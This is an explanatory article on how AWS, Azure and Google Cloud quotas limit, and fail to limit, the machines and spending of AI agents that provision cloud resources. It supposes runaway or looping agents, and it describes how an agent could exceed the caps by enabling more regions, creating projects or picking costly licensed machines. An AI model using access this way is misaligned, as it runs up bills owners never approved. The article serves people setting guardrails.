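# Cloud service quotas and GPU instance limits as a brake on AI agents that provision infrastructure

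## What is a cloud quota, and what does it stop?

A cloud quota is a provider's cap on how much of a resource a customer may hold at once, such as virtual machines, processor cores or graphics chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all set such caps. These providers rent out computing hardware through programming interfaces (APIs), so a program can request a machine and soon have it running at the customer's expense. The APIs for creating, changing and deleting resources make up the control plane. Quotas apply at this level, so they can block a new machine but don't restrict what an existing one does.

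An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, often for many steps without a person approving each one. An agent is easy to connect to a cloud through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking language models to outside tools. The AWS MCP Server, generally available by May 2026, lets an agent call any of more than 15,000 AWS API operations with its user's existing credentials. Google runs a similar server for its virtual machines, and Google Cloud's *Use the Compute Engine remote MCP server* includes a sample prompt requesting a machine with an NVIDIA T4 GPU. An agent is subject to the same quotas as a person or an ordinary script using the same account.

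### Accounts, regions and vCPUs

Compute quotas generally apply to the container that holds a customer's resources, which AWS calls an account. The nearest equivalent is a subscription on Azure and a project on Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud, usage in one project does not affect another project's quota. Microsoft likewise enforces Azure quotas per subscription.

Most compute quotas also apply separately to each region, a geographic group of data centres that the provider divides into zones. In Microsoft's example, a customer who needs 30 virtual processor cores in West Europe requests 30 there, and the quota in every other region doesn't change.

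An instance is a virtual machine. Instances come in types of different sizes, and types built for similar purposes form a family. Providers mostly count instances by their vCPUs, or virtual processor cores. AWS (2019) introduced vCPU limits, with one limit for all the standard families together and separate limits for the specialised families: F for reprogrammable chips, G for graphics, P for general-purpose GPU computing and X for large memory. Customers can mix instance sizes under one limit. According to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, a quota of 256 vCPUs allows 32 instances with 8 vCPUs each, or 16 instances with 16 each.

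Accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar chips used for machine learning, usually have their own quotas, so an account with ample quota for ordinary machines may have none for GPU machines. Google Cloud counts GPU quota by the chip and tells customers to request it for each GPU model in each region, plus a global quota covering all GPU types in all regions.

One machine can fall under several caps, and the one with the least room left sets the limit. Azure caps the total vCPUs in a region and the vCPUs in each machine family, and Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* states that a new machine must fit within both. Some new Google Cloud accounts have a global vCPU quota on top of the regional ones. In Google Cloud's example, a customer with 48 vCPUs left in a region but only 32 left globally can launch 32.

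### One request, from credentials to bill

Suppose an agent with AWS credentials needs a 2-vCPU machine to run some tests. It sends a launch request to EC2, AWS's virtual machine service.

The request must carry valid credentials. AWS's *How IAM works* describes how IAM, the AWS identity system, matches them to a user, role or application that the account trusts and then evaluates the policies that apply. IAM refuses the request unless a policy allows the operation, and one explicit denial overrides any number of policies that allow it.

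The request also counts towards a rate limit, which caps how many API requests an account may make in a given period. AWS applies it per account and region, according to *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, and keeps it separate from the vCPU quotas. An agent that sends requests too fast gets an error even if it has launched nothing.

AWS then checks the quota, and the launch fails if the new machine would take the account's vCPU usage in that region over the cap. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, the customer can then use less or request an increase. A launch request within quota can still fail, because a quota doesn't guarantee capacity, which is available hardware of the right kind in the right place.

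Each of these checks has its own error code. The codes below come from the throttling guide and from AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* and *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues*.

| Check | What the request needs | EC2 error on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Valid credentials | AuthFailure |
| Permission | A policy that allows the launch, and none that denies it | UnauthorizedOperation |
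| Rate limit | Few enough recent API requests | RequestLimitExceeded |
| Quota | Room under the cap | InstanceLimitExceeded |
| Capacity | Free hardware | InsufficientInstanceCapacity |

The order in which a cloud provider checks a request has to be partly inferred. Microsoft documents the early checks for Azure, where every request passes through Azure Resource Manager, which authenticates and authorizes it before forwarding it to the relevant service. *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* adds that Azure Resource Manager also does a first round of throttling. The service then applies its own rate limits. Microsoft is less specific about the later checks, saying that Azure checks quota and capacity separately. AWS lists quota and capacity errors separately in its troubleshooting guide and does not say which check comes first.

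The difference between those last two refusals matters for an agent. Capacity changes often, and AWS advises callers who hit a shortage to wait a few minutes and try again, or to request fewer machines or a different type. When a quota is full, Google Cloud says the task will keep failing until the customer has enough quota for it. An agent that responds to both errors with a retry loop will sometimes get past a shortage, but it will get past a full quota only if somebody frees room or raises the cap.

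If the request passes every check, the machine starts. AWS bills on-demand instances, which customers rent at list price without a commitment, for each second they run, with a minimum of 60 seconds. The provider checks the quota again only when the account launches another machine or restarts a stopped one.

On Google Cloud, the agent similarly calls a tool named create_instance and must supply a project, a zone and a name. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the machine type and any accelerators as optional, and an agent that leaves out the type gets a default. The tool has no field for a budget or an end date.

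### Caps on holdings, caps on requests and limits nobody can raise

Providers use "quota" for more than one kind of limit. Google Cloud has allocation quotas, which limit how much of a resource a customer holds, rate quotas, which limit how fast the customer consumes it, and a third type for long operations running at the same time. In discussions of virtual machines, "quota" alone usually means an allocation quota, and "rate limit" is the clearer name for a rate quota.

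A customer who has used up a rate quota of 1,000 requests a day gets another 1,000 at midnight Pacific Time, but an allocation quota does not reset. In Google's example, a customer with a quota of 100 machines already has 99 and asks for ten more. The whole request fails, even though there is room for one. To get all ten, the customer must delete nine machines or obtain a higher quota.

Providers differ in what they count against a quota, and an agent trying to free up quota could easily get this wrong. AWS does not count stopped instances, so stopping one makes room for another, but it does count capacity reservations (hardware the customer has set aside in advance) even when nothing is running on them. Azure still counts a machine that the customer has shut down and deallocated, and Microsoft tells customers who need more cores to delete machines or request an increase. Google Cloud's vCPU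 quota covers running machines and reservations, while a separate quota on the number of machines includes those that are not running.

Other limits cannot be changed on request. Google Cloud calls these system limits and gives maximum file sizes as an example. Microsoft describes an adjustable limit as having a default and a maximum, which people informally call the soft limit and the hard limit. Support staff can raise the value above the default but never above the maximum. Most of the quotas an agent meets when creating machines are adjustable, so it matters who may request an increase.

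The default quota is the limit a provider documents for accounts that have not requested a change, while the applied quota is the limit in force for a given account. AWS's *What is Service Quotas?* describes applied quotas as increases over the default, but the limit in force can also be lower than a customer expects. For example, Google Cloud may give free trial accounts lower quotas than billed accounts. Anyone relying on a quota to restrain an agent therefore needs to know the applied quota for the agent's account and region.

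### Why providers set them

AWS says it sets quotas on new accounts to help customers ramp up gradually and to reduce the chance of a large bill from an unexpected spike in usage. Google emphasizes that its quotas "protect the community of Google Cloud users" by preventing unforeseen spikes, and says elsewhere that they also help customers manage their own resources. Microsoft says quotas should protect customers from badly sized deployments and mistaken consumption, and that they reduce Azure's own exposure to deceptive use and unexpected demand.

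A runaway agent is close to the case that AWS and Microsoft describe, since an agent stuck in a loop produces a spike in usage that nobody ordered. But the two purposes of a quota call for different limits. A cap that is small relative to the provider's stock of hardware can protect other customers, but preventing a ruinous bill requires a cap that is small relative to the customer's means. A bill that is trivial for a bank could ruin a student. Default quotas take no account of what the customer can afford, and AWS accordingly says only that quotas make large bills less likely, without promising a ceiling.

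### What a quota does not measure

An agent with a quota of 5 vCPUs can run two machines with 2 vCPUs each. The provider would refuse to launch a third, which would bring usage to 6 vCPUs, even if the agent needed it for only one minute. The first two can run for a year, a total of 17,520 machine-hours, without exceeding the quota.

A quota does not measure spending, because it counts neither running time nor price. AWS, for example, puts general-purpose and memory-heavy families under the same standard quota, so a vCPU in an expensive machine uses as much of the quota as a vCPU in a cheap one. Microsoft says that a higher quota costs nothing in itself, because charges are based on usage. A quota does limit how fast a bill can grow, since only so many machines can run at once, but the total also depends on prices and how long the machines run.

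A quota also doesn't measure whether anybody wants the work. The two machines count the same whether they are running the tests their owner asked for or the agent finished those tests months ago and left them on. The count also doesn't depend on who launched them. All the applications in a Google Cloud project share its quotas, so an agent that fills the quota with useless machines can block a launch that the owner needs. Google recommends a separate identity for agents so that customers can control and monitor what the agents access. The identity also helps customers trace who did what, but the agent needs its own project to get a separate vCPU quota.

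Other controls cover some of what a quota leaves out. Permissions determine which operations an identity may perform, so a customer could use them to restrict an agent to reading data. A budget alert notifies someone when recorded spending passes a chosen amount, but it leaves the machines running. A hard spending cap cuts off paid usage once charges reach a set amount, regardless of which machines ran or for how long. In the case of the two forgotten machines, the quota only prevented a third from being started, whereas an alert might have led someone to shut them down after a month, and a cap would have ended the run at a known cost.

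## How much can a new account launch by default?

By default, a new AWS account can run up to 5 vCPUs of ordinary machines in each region and no GPU machines. A pay-as-you-go Azure subscription gets 20 vCPUs per region and usually no GPUs. Google Cloud publishes no single figure because quotas vary by project. Actual limits often differ from these defaults, and users have reported new accounts that could not launch even a very small machine.

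The AWS figures below come from AWS's guide to on-demand instances and its *Spot Instance quotas*, which covers cheaper machines that AWS can take back. Most of the Azure figures come from Microsoft's list of subscription limits and its *Quota operations guide*. Microsoft counts in cores, which here means vCPUs. An Enterprise Agreement is Microsoft's contract for large organisations.

| Account | On-demand vCPUs | Spot vCPUs | GPU machines | Date of figures |
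|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 5 per region for all standard families together | 5 per region for the same families | 0 | August 2026 (spot: July 2026) |
| Azure, pay-as-you-go | 20 per region in total, and 20 per family | 20 per region | Usually 0 | May 2026 (GPUs: 2024 and 2025) |
| Azure, Enterprise Agreement | 350 per region in total, and 350 per family | No separate figure | Usually 0 | May 2026 (GPUs: 2024 and 2025) |
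| Google Cloud | Varies by project | Uses the on-demand quota until the customer requests a separate one | Varies; 0 in one user's report | August 2026 (user's report: 2026) |

### AWS: 5 vCPUs, or 1, or 1,152

Nine standard instance families share the 5 vCPUs. A "large" AWS machine usually has 2 vCPUs, an "xlarge" 4 and a "2xlarge" 8, so a new account can run one xlarge with 1 vCPU left over, but not a 2xlarge.

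Nine other on-demand quotas start at 0. They cover GPU machines (the P and G families), machines with AWS's own AI chips (Trn and Inf), and some machines without accelerators, such as those with very large memory. If an agent tries to start even the smallest GPU machine in a new account, AWS refuses the request.

These on-demand figures come from the AWS European Sovereign Cloud edition of the guide, and AWS warns that its services can vary by region. But the general spot guide has the same pattern of 5 and 0. A user who posted the question *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances* on AWS's re:Post forum also found a default of 5 for on-demand machines.

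Spot machines have their own quotas, so an account at the defaults can hold 10 standard vCPUs in a region, 5 on-demand and 5 spot. A spot request counts toward the quota as soon as the customer makes it, whereas an on-demand machine counts only once it is running. If an agent terminates its spot machines without cancelling their requests, those requests keep using quota until AWS detects the terminations and closes them.

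AWS's *Amazon EC2 FAQs* give much higher defaults. As of late July 2026, they still listed 1,152 vCPUs for the standard families and 128 each for F, G, Inf, P and X. The text around those numbers looks old. It describes the switch from counting instances to counting vCPUs as still under way, although AWS opened it to customers in September 2019. It also mentions five limits just above a table of six, while the current guide has ten.

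The FAQs add that new accounts may start lower, so they don't strictly contradict the guide. AWS also raises quotas automatically as an account's usage grows, so an established account may well have a quota close to the FAQ figures. For a new account, 5 is the better guess, and using the FAQ number instead would overestimate what an agent could launch by a factor of 230. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a customer who assumes the quota is 5 may give an agent credentials to a busy, years-old account whose quota AWS raised long ago.

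Some accounts start below the documented default of 5 vCPUs. In *New AWS India account*, a re:Post question from about May 2026, a user with a quota of 1 vCPU couldn't launch a t3.micro, a small machine in AWS's free tier, because it has 2 vCPUs. The general size table in the FAQs lists a micro machine as having 1 vCPU, with a note that some types differ, so a person or agent planning from that table would have expected the launch to work. The reply explained that new accounts, or accounts with little usage history, can have quotas below the standard default. It's unclear from one post how common this is.

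### Azure: a total for the region and a cap for each family

Azure's default limit of 20 vCPUs applies to each machine family in a region and also to the region as a whole. Microsoft gives the reason in a footnote: "For security, subscriptions default to 20 cores to prevent large core deployments." Without the regional limit, an agent that had filled its D-series quota could launch more machines from the F series or any of Azure's many other families. In Microsoft's example, a subscription with a regional limit of 30 cores and quotas of 30 for both the A and D series can run 30 single-core machines in any mix, not 60.

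The regional total is a weaker limit than it looks. Microsoft's *Increase regional vCPU quotas* explains that when a customer requests more quota for one family, Azure raises the regional total by the same amount. If a pay-as-you-go customer gets the D-series quota raised from 20 to 50, the regional total also rises from 20 to 50, and other families can use any of the extra room that the D series doesn't.

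Spot machines have a separate default quota of 20 vCPUs, so a pay-as-you-go subscription can hold 40 vCPUs in a region. An Enterprise Agreement subscription starts with 350 on-demand vCPUs, so an agent with the same instructions could launch over 17 times as many on-demand vCPUs there as in a pay-as-you-go subscription.

The published limit of 20 regional vCPUs appears in real subscriptions. Edwards (2026), in *Issue Creating App Service Plans (quota and resource provider enabled)*, reported a Visual Studio subscription with 0 of 20 vCPUs in use in every region. Edwards still couldn't set up web hosting, because the separate quota for Azure's App Service was 0. So the vCPU quota is a poor guide to what an agent can create in Azure's other services.

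GPU families are the main exception to the default quota of 20 vCPUs per family. According to Microsoft, the quota for the NCv3 series, whose machines carry up to four NVIDIA V100 GPUs, starts at 0 in every region, and trial and Visual Studio subscriptions can't use the series at all. In *Insufficient vcpu quota requested 6, remaining 0 for family standardNCSv3Family*, Varma (2025) reported that a machine needing 6 vCPUs from this family failed in East Asia, even though the subscription had general quota available there. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that the family typically starts at 0 even when the general quota is higher. Pranav (2024) was also refused newer A100 GPUs, and according to the reply on Microsoft's forum, the same rule applies to the whole N series, Azure's GPU range.

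Free and credit-funded subscriptions can start even lower. Khirhy B (2026) could not create a machine on a free trial, and a reply said that some trials have no compute quota. Microsoft doesn't grant increases to free trials, so the remedy was to upgrade to pay-as-you-go, which brings the standard quotas. Kale's (2026) new subscription had a limit of 0 in the chosen region, which a reply called common for new or free-tier subscriptions.

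The cause is less clear in *My subscription cannot deploy even small standard VM* (Minhaz, 2026). Minhaz was using startup credits, and Azure refused several small machine sizes in several regions as "not available". People who replied blamed low or zero quotas for those machine families, but Minhaz had not posted the actual figures, and the Microsoft moderator asked for them. Azure also blocks some families for some types of subscription, which could produce much the same message.

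### Google Cloud: separate pools and a global cap

Google Cloud gives most machine families their own vCPU quota in each region, though E2 and N1 share one. The documentation describes no regional total like Azure's, so a project that has filled its N2 quota may still have room for C3 machines in the same region. Google also caps the number of machines, automatically setting the limit at ten times the regular CPU quota. Machines with at least one vCPU each will reach the CPU quota first, but stopped machines can accumulate until they reach the machine cap.

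Some new accounts have a global vCPU quota called "CPUs (All Regions)". Free trials have their own quotas, but the quota documentation doesn't list the numbers.

Unlike AWS and Azure, Google Cloud doesn't automatically give spot machines a separate quota. These machines, which Google also calls preemptible, count against the standard quota until a customer requests a separate one. After Google grants the request, they can use only the new quota.

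In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user wanted a single T4 or L4 GPU to train a Korean text-to-speech model. Billing was active, but the global GPU quota, "GPUs (all regions)", was 0, and so were the regional quotas for T4 and L4 GPUs. Raising only a regional quota would not have helped, because a GPU machine must fit within both the regional and global quotas. The user couldn't raise the global quota in the console, which accepted only a new value "between 0 and 0".

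Google's specialised GPU machines, such as the A3 and G2 series, don't require CPU quota, so a low regional vCPU quota won't stop an agent from creating one, and the GPU quota is the only limit. For the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 chips, Google offers no standard quota, only quotas for preemptible machines and for customers who commit to a purchase in advance.

### Adding up the regions

AWS gives a new account a separate default quota in each region, so an agent that has used its 5 vCPUs in Ohio can use another 5 in Oregon. AWS's *Amazon EC2 endpoints and quotas* listed 34 regions in August 2026, excluding two for US government use. If the account had enabled all 34, the documented default would allow 170 on-demand vCPUs and another 170 on spot. The FAQ figure would bring the on-demand total to 39,168.

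Azure's quotas also leave this gap because Microsoft applies them "for each individual region, not for the entire subscription". The regional total prevents an agent from getting more vCPUs by switching VM families within a region, but the agent can still get more by using other regions. Across ten regions, it could launch 200 on-demand vCPUs at the pay-as-you-go default, or 3,500 at the Enterprise Agreement default.

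Regional quotas add up across regions unless a global quota caps the total. If q(f, r) is the quota on family f in region r, an AWS account can hold at most Σ q(f, r), summed over all families and regions. The same sum applies on Azure, except that no region can contribute more than its regional total. A Google Cloud project with a global quota G can hold at most min(G, Σ q(f, r)), so G is the limit whenever the sum is larger.

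Suppose a project has a quota of 8 vCPUs for each of five machine families in each of ten regions. An agent could run 400 vCPUs by using every quota in full, but a global quota of 12 would limit it to 12 across all regions.

The default GPU quota is 0, so a new account can't launch any GPUs, even across 34 regions. Google Cloud's global GPU quota makes a difference once a customer has obtained some regional quota. Suppose a team gets approval for eight L4 GPUs in each of three Google Cloud regions, so that it can use whichever region has free hardware, and has a global GPU quota of eight. An agent in that project can hold eight GPUs in total. With equivalent approvals in three AWS regions, it could hold 24.

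Only some new Google Cloud accounts and projects have a global CPU quota, so a customer has to check for one before relying on it. The quota covers a single project, and a second project comes with its own quotas. Google Cloud can restrict how many projects a customer creates, whereas Microsoft allows unlimited subscriptions in one organisation's directory. An agent with permission to create accounts, subscriptions or projects could get around any of the caps described here, so an agent that only needs machines shouldn't have that permission.

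### Finding the quota an account really has

An account's quota depends on the published default, the account's age and usage, the type of subscription and the machine family. The default can also change. Google introduces new defaults gradually, and its console can show a new value before it applies. In Google's example, the console shows a quota of 300 firewall rules while the project can still create only 200. Google advises customers to use the command line to check the quota in such cases.

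All three providers have commands for this, and an agent with permission to read quotas can run them before it tries to launch anything.

| Provider | Command | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | `aws service-quotas get-service-quota --service-code ec2 --quota-code L-34B43A08 --region us-east-1` | One applied quota in one region, here the spot quota for standard families |
| Azure | `az vm list-usage --location "Central US" -o table` | Usage and limits for one region, including the total and each family |
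| Google Cloud | `gcloud compute regions describe REGION` | Quotas for one region |
| Google Cloud | `gcloud compute project-info describe --project PROJECT_ID` | Project-wide quotas |

Each AWS quota has its own code, so a full check means running the command for every quota in every region. Azure's output lists both a regional vCPU limit and a limit for each machine family, and a new machine has to fit under both. In Microsoft's sample, the region has used 29 of its 100 vCPUs, and one D-series family has used 8 of its own 100. The family can add only 71 more vCPUs because of the regional limit, although its own limit would allow 92.

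Google Cloud's console can omit quotas from its list, so a machine type with no listed quota may still have a limit of 0. In *Automatically-generated 0-value compute quotas*, jwrackware described software that creates machines for customers and sometimes picks the machine type itself, much as an agent would. The console listed no quota for N4 machines in the us-west4 region, but jwrackware's attempt to launch one failed with a limit of 0, and the quota then appeared in the list. According to a reply, the limit had been 0 all along, and the console had not displayed it. jwrackware also asked how software could work out the effective quota in advance, since the console showed several overlapping system limits, some at 0 and some higher.

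On Azure, a subscription with enough quota may still be unable to launch a machine, because Microsoft blocks certain machine families in certain regions or zones depending on the subscription type. The command `Get-AzComputeResourceSku` marks blocked families as `NotAvailableForSubscription`. Microsoft advises customers to check for that mark before requesting more quota, because a higher quota won't remove the block.

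## How much can be spent without exceeding a default quota?

The default quotas of a new AWS account let an agent spend about $2,200 a month on ordinary machines, or about $31,000 if it picks expensive hardware and adds licensed database software. One 8-GPU machine, which needs a higher quota, can add another $103,000 a month. These totals assume the machines run continuously for 30 days. Instance quotas don't cover model inference or long-term purchase commitments, either of which could cost more than all the machines together.

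### Turning a quota into a bound

For one machine family in one region, the most an agent can spend in an hour is roughly the vCPU quota times the highest hourly price per vCPU in that family. Adding up the families and regions over T hours gives an upper bound B:

B = T × Σ q(f, r) × p(f, r)

As before, q(f, r) is the quota on family f in region r. The price p(f, r) is the highest hourly price per vCPU for that family and region, including any software licence that the provider bills with the machine. If spot machines have their own quota, they add a second sum of the same form, usually at lower prices. Neither the quota nor the price list limits T.

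Providers rent whole machines, so the real maximum is usually somewhat below B. The d2.xlarge, an AWS machine with 4 vCPUs and three large hard disks, costs $0.69 an hour in Northern Virginia according to CloudPrice's *d2.xlarge*. That is $0.1725 per vCPU, so the formula gives $0.8625 an hour for a quota of 5 vCPUs. But only one d2.xlarge fits within that quota, so an agent running it alone spends $0.69 an hour. The agent could fill the last vCPU with an is4gen.medium, which Holori's *AWS is4gen.medium Price* lists at $0.1441 an hour, for a total of $0.8341. This rounding matters less as quotas grow. A quota of 1,152 vCPUs holds exactly 288 of the 4-vCPU machines.

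The choice of machine matters much more. An ordinary 4-vCPU machine, the m8g.xlarge, costs $0.1795 an hour in the same region, according to CloudPrice's *m8g.xlarge*. That is about $0.045 per vCPU, roughly a quarter of the d2.xlarge's price, yet both machines count equally against the same quota. Extra memory also raises the price per vCPU, although AWS gives its largest-memory families separate quotas that start at 0.

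Licensed software can cost several times as much as the hardware. AWS's *Optimize CPUs for License-Included instances* gives the example of a 32-vCPU machine that runs Windows and SQL Server Enterprise, Microsoft's top database edition, for 100 hours with half its vCPUs switched off. The machine costs $211.68 and the licence $673.60, at $0.421 for each active vCPU-hour. With all 32 vCPUs active, the licence would cost $1,347.20, more than six times the price of the machine. An agent can incur this charge by choosing a machine image that includes the software, and launching it uses no more quota than launching the same machine with Linux.

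AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists smaller surcharges. Some low-cost machines can cost an extra $0.05 per vCPU-hour on Linux and $0.096 on Windows when they run above their baseline speed. Memory encryption on certain AMD machines adds 10% to the hourly rate.

The formula also assumes that a customer pays only for the time a machine occupies quota. That is false when an agent keeps replacing machines, so T must then mean billed hours. Under AWS's 60-second minimum, an agent that terminates a machine after 10 seconds pays for a full minute, and it can soon use the same quota for another machine. For operating systems other than Linux and Windows, AWS bills part of an hour as a full hour, so an agent that replaced such a machine every five minutes would pay for 12 machine-hours every hour.

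### A new AWS account

AWS automatically enables 17 regions in a new account (AWS, 2025). With a default quota of 5 on-demand vCPUs per region, the account can run 85 in total. The table applies Northern Virginia prices to all 17 regions.

| In each of 17 regions | Per hour | Per day | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One m8g.xlarge | $3.05 | $73 | $2,197 |
| One d2.xlarge and one is4gen.medium | $14.18 | $340 | $10,209 |
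| The same two machines, with SQL Server Enterprise on the d2.xlarge | $42.81 | $1,027 | $30,822 |

The most expensive case costs 14 times as much as the cheapest, and the licence accounts for two thirds of the higher cost. SQL Server fits within the default quota, since AWS's *Compare SQL Server editions* prices it on a machine with 4 vCPUs. Customers can reduce the licence fee by switching off vCPUs, but AWS's *Rules for specifying CPU options for an Amazon EC2 instance* sets a minimum of four, so they save nothing on a machine this small.

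These totals could be too high or too low. AWS may not sell all of these combinations in every region, which would lower the last two rows. But some regions charge more than Virginia does. The d2.xlarge costs up to $0.957 an hour, 39% more, and the m8g.xlarge costs up to $0.2861, 59% more. An older type, the i2.xlarge, costs $0.853 an hour in Virginia and would add about $2,000 a month to either of the last two rows. Filling the separate spot quota could at most double the totals, as long as spot machines cost no more than on-demand ones.

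An agent could double these amounts again by enabling the 17 regions that are off by default. Enabling a region requires the `account:EnableRegion` permission, is free, and usually takes a few minutes, though sometimes several hours. AWS processes up to six requests per account at a time, so an agent could enable all 17 regions in three batches. With 34 regions, the most expensive case costs $61,643 a month.

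Turning a region off again doesn't stop the spending. AWS leaves the machines there running and keeps charging for them, but the account's identities lose access to them. A customer or agent that disables regions to clean up could therefore be left paying for machines it can't reach.

The quota is the biggest uncertainty. Cloudsoft's *aws ec2 on demand instance limits advice on changes*, written when customers were moving to vCPU limits, gives AWS's documented starting quota for standard machines as 1,152 vCPUs, which still appears in the AWS FAQs. An account with that quota in 17 regions could run 4,896 m8g.xlarge machines for about $633,000 a month. That is 288 times the cost in the table's first row, whereas choosing the most expensive machine and licence multiplies the cost by only 14. A worst-case estimate for an existing account should therefore start with its applied quotas, before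 considering which machines an agent might choose.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Maximum spending is simpler to calculate on Azure, which caps the total number of vCPUs in each region. The most an agent can spend in a region in an hour is that cap times the highest hourly price per vCPU among the VM families available to it.

The totals below assume a price of $0.05 per vCPU-hour for both Azure and Google Cloud. This is a round figure slightly above AWS's per-vCPU price for the m8g.xlarge, and doesn't come from either company's price list. The Google Cloud rows reuse the earlier example of a project with 8 vCPUs for each of five families in each of ten regions.

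| Account | On-demand vCPUs | Per day | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure pay-as-you-go, one region | 20 | $24 | $720 |
| Azure pay-as-you-go, ten regions | 200 | $240 | $7,200 |
| Azure Enterprise Agreement, one region | 350 | $420 | $12,600 |
| Azure Enterprise Agreement, ten regions | 3,500 | $4,200 | $126,000 |
| Google Cloud, no global CPU quota | 400 | $480 | $14,400 |
| Google Cloud, global CPU quota of 12 | 12 | $14.40 | $432 |

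At this price, an agent can spend more in one region on an Enterprise Agreement subscription than in ten regions on a pay-as-you-go subscription. A large company may not mind a $12,600 mistake, but the higher default also applies to a small experimental subscription set up for an agent under the same contract.

Every figure in the table is proportional to the price per vCPU-hour. At $0.50, about what AWS charges for SQL Server Enterprise on fairly ordinary hardware, the Enterprise Agreement total for ten regions would be $1.26 million a month.

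Two of Azure's rules can lower the actual maximum spend. Microsoft's blocks on certain machine families may rule out the most expensive machines, and deallocated machines take up quota that running ones could use. On AWS, where stopping a machine frees its quota, an agent could keep launching and stopping machines while their disks accumulated.

The sum has more terms for Google Cloud, because *Allocation quotas* lists 24 separate vCPU pools, not counting those for preemptible and GPU machines. Google doesn't publish default values for them, and some may be 0, as jwrackware found with N4. The 400 vCPUs are therefore only an example, and a customer needs the project's own quotas to calculate a real bound.

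A global CPU quota removes most of that uncertainty. If the quota is G, the project can't spend more per hour than G times the highest price per vCPU in any family and region, however many pools it has. In the example, the global quota cuts the maximum by 97%. Google's specialised GPU machines fall outside the CPU quota, so the maximum must also include the number of GPUs allowed times the price per GPU.

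### Adding one 8-GPU machine

AWS's large GPU machines have 192 vCPUs each, so running one requires a P-family quota of at least 192 vCPUs. The H100 price below is from Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, and the B200 and B300 prices are from Vantage's *p6-b200.48xlarge* and *p6-b300.48xlarge*. Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* listed the same B300 price in May 2026.

| Machine | GPUs | Per hour | Per day | Per month |
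|---|---|---|---|---|
| p5.48xlarge | 8 NVIDIA H100 | $55.04 | $1,321 | $39,629 |
| p6-b200.48xlarge | 8 NVIDIA B200 | $113.93 | $2,734 | $82,032 |
| p6-b300.48xlarge | 8 NVIDIA B300 | $142.42 | $3,418 | $102,540 |

One B300 machine costs as much per hour as 793 m8g.xlarge machines. If the customer from the AWS example gets quota for one B300 machine, the monthly maximum rises from $2,197 to $104,737 when the other machines are ordinary, and from $30,822 to $133,361 when they are licensed. The B300 machine accounts for 98% of the $104,737 and 77% of the $133,361.

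Per vCPU, the p6-b300 costs $0.74 an hour, not much more than the licensed d2.xlarge at $0.59. The total is so much higher mostly because the quota is larger. The p6-b300 comes in only one size, so an agent with a P quota of 191 vCPUs can't launch it at all, while an agent with a quota of 192 can spend $142 an hour.

AWS applies one quota to the whole P family, so a customer may allow more spending than it intended. If a team requests 192 vCPUs so that an agent can train a model on the H100 machine, the agent can also launch a B300 machine at 2.6 times the price. Newer machines may widen the price gap. AiSeek's *AWS makes Vera Rubin UltraServers generally available* (2026) reported in December that AWS had released the P7-Rubin, which also has eight GPUs and 2.6 times the GPU compute of the B300 machine. Google Cloud sets GPU quotas per model, so quota for eight H100s doesn't let an agent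 start eight B200s.

### Charges that instance quotas don't count

Setting every vCPU quota correctly still doesn't cap a customer's total bill. The 230 EC2 quotas listed by the reference site AWS Fundamentals don't cover model inference, serverless functions or managed databases, which AWS sells as separate services. The table shows what limits charges for these services on AWS, and for some purchases made through EC2 itself.

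| Charge | What limits it | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference (Amazon Bedrock) | Tokens and requests per minute, for each model | $6,000 an hour per quota, at 10 million tokens a minute and an assumed $10 per million |
| Serverless functions (AWS Lambda) | The number running at once | That number × memory per function × memory price, plus a fee per request |
| Serverless containers (AWS Fargate) | A vCPU quota of their own | Quota × price per vCPU-hour, plus memory |
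| Managed databases (Amazon RDS) | Separate RDS quotas | Number of databases × hourly price, including licences |
| Managed machine-learning endpoints (Amazon SageMaker) | Separate SageMaker quotas | Number of machines × hourly price |
| Marketplace software | The quota on the machines that run it, if any | Depends on the seller's fee |
| GPU Capacity Blocks | Default quota of 0 | Nothing at the default; $761.90 an hour for one 72-GPU server if allowed |
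| Reserved Instances | 20 purchases a month per region, or per zone | About $6.1 million for 20 large GPU machines in one region for a year |
| Savings Plans | No EC2 quota | No maximum |

Inference and commitments are the largest expenses possible within default quotas. Either can cost more than the GPU machine, and an account whose GPU quota is still 0 may have access to both.

#### Model inference

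Bedrock is AWS's service for calling language models through an API. It charges for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The customer never launches a machine, so an agent can use Bedrock even with a GPU quota of 0.

Amazon Bedrock's quotas are rate limits. *AWS Bedrock Quota Manager* (Jamison, 2026) describes simultaneous limits on tokens per minute and requests per minute. AWS sets these separately for each model and each way of routing requests (within one region, across several regions, or worldwide). Some models also have a version that accepts longer inputs and has its own quotas. An agent that has reached the token limit on one model can therefore switch to another, much as it could switch machine families.

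If k(m) is the per-minute token quota for model m and c(m) is the highest price per token, the most an agent can spend on inference in an hour is 60 × Σ k(m) × c(m), with a separate term for each routing quota. The request limit may lower this maximum. In Jamison's example, 100 requests a minute at 500 tokens each use only 50,000 tokens a minute, even if the token quota is higher. An agent that sends long documents or its entire working history with every request will reach the token limit first.

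At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a quota of 100,000 tokens a minute allows spending of $60 an hour, slightly more than the H100 machine costs. Jamison gives 10 million tokens a minute as a typical maximum for cross-region quotas that customers request through the API. That would allow $6,000 an hour, or $144,000 a day, on one model. An account's default may be far lower and varies by model, so a customer has to look up the current value.

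A token quota comes closer to a spending limit than a vCPU quota, because customers pay by the token. A customer who knows the token quota and prices can calculate the maximum daily bill without guessing which machine the agent will choose. However, disabling regions doesn't confine this spending, because AWS can send cross-region requests to regions that the customer has never enabled.

#### Functions, databases and marketplace software

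Serverless functions and containers run code without the customer managing a virtual machine. AWS limits how many Lambda functions can run at once, so the bound on spending is that number times the maximum memory per function times the price of memory. An agent that can edit a function's settings can also raise its memory, so a large quota can allow high spending even if the functions are currently small. Azure's equivalents also have quotas, as Edwards found with App Service.

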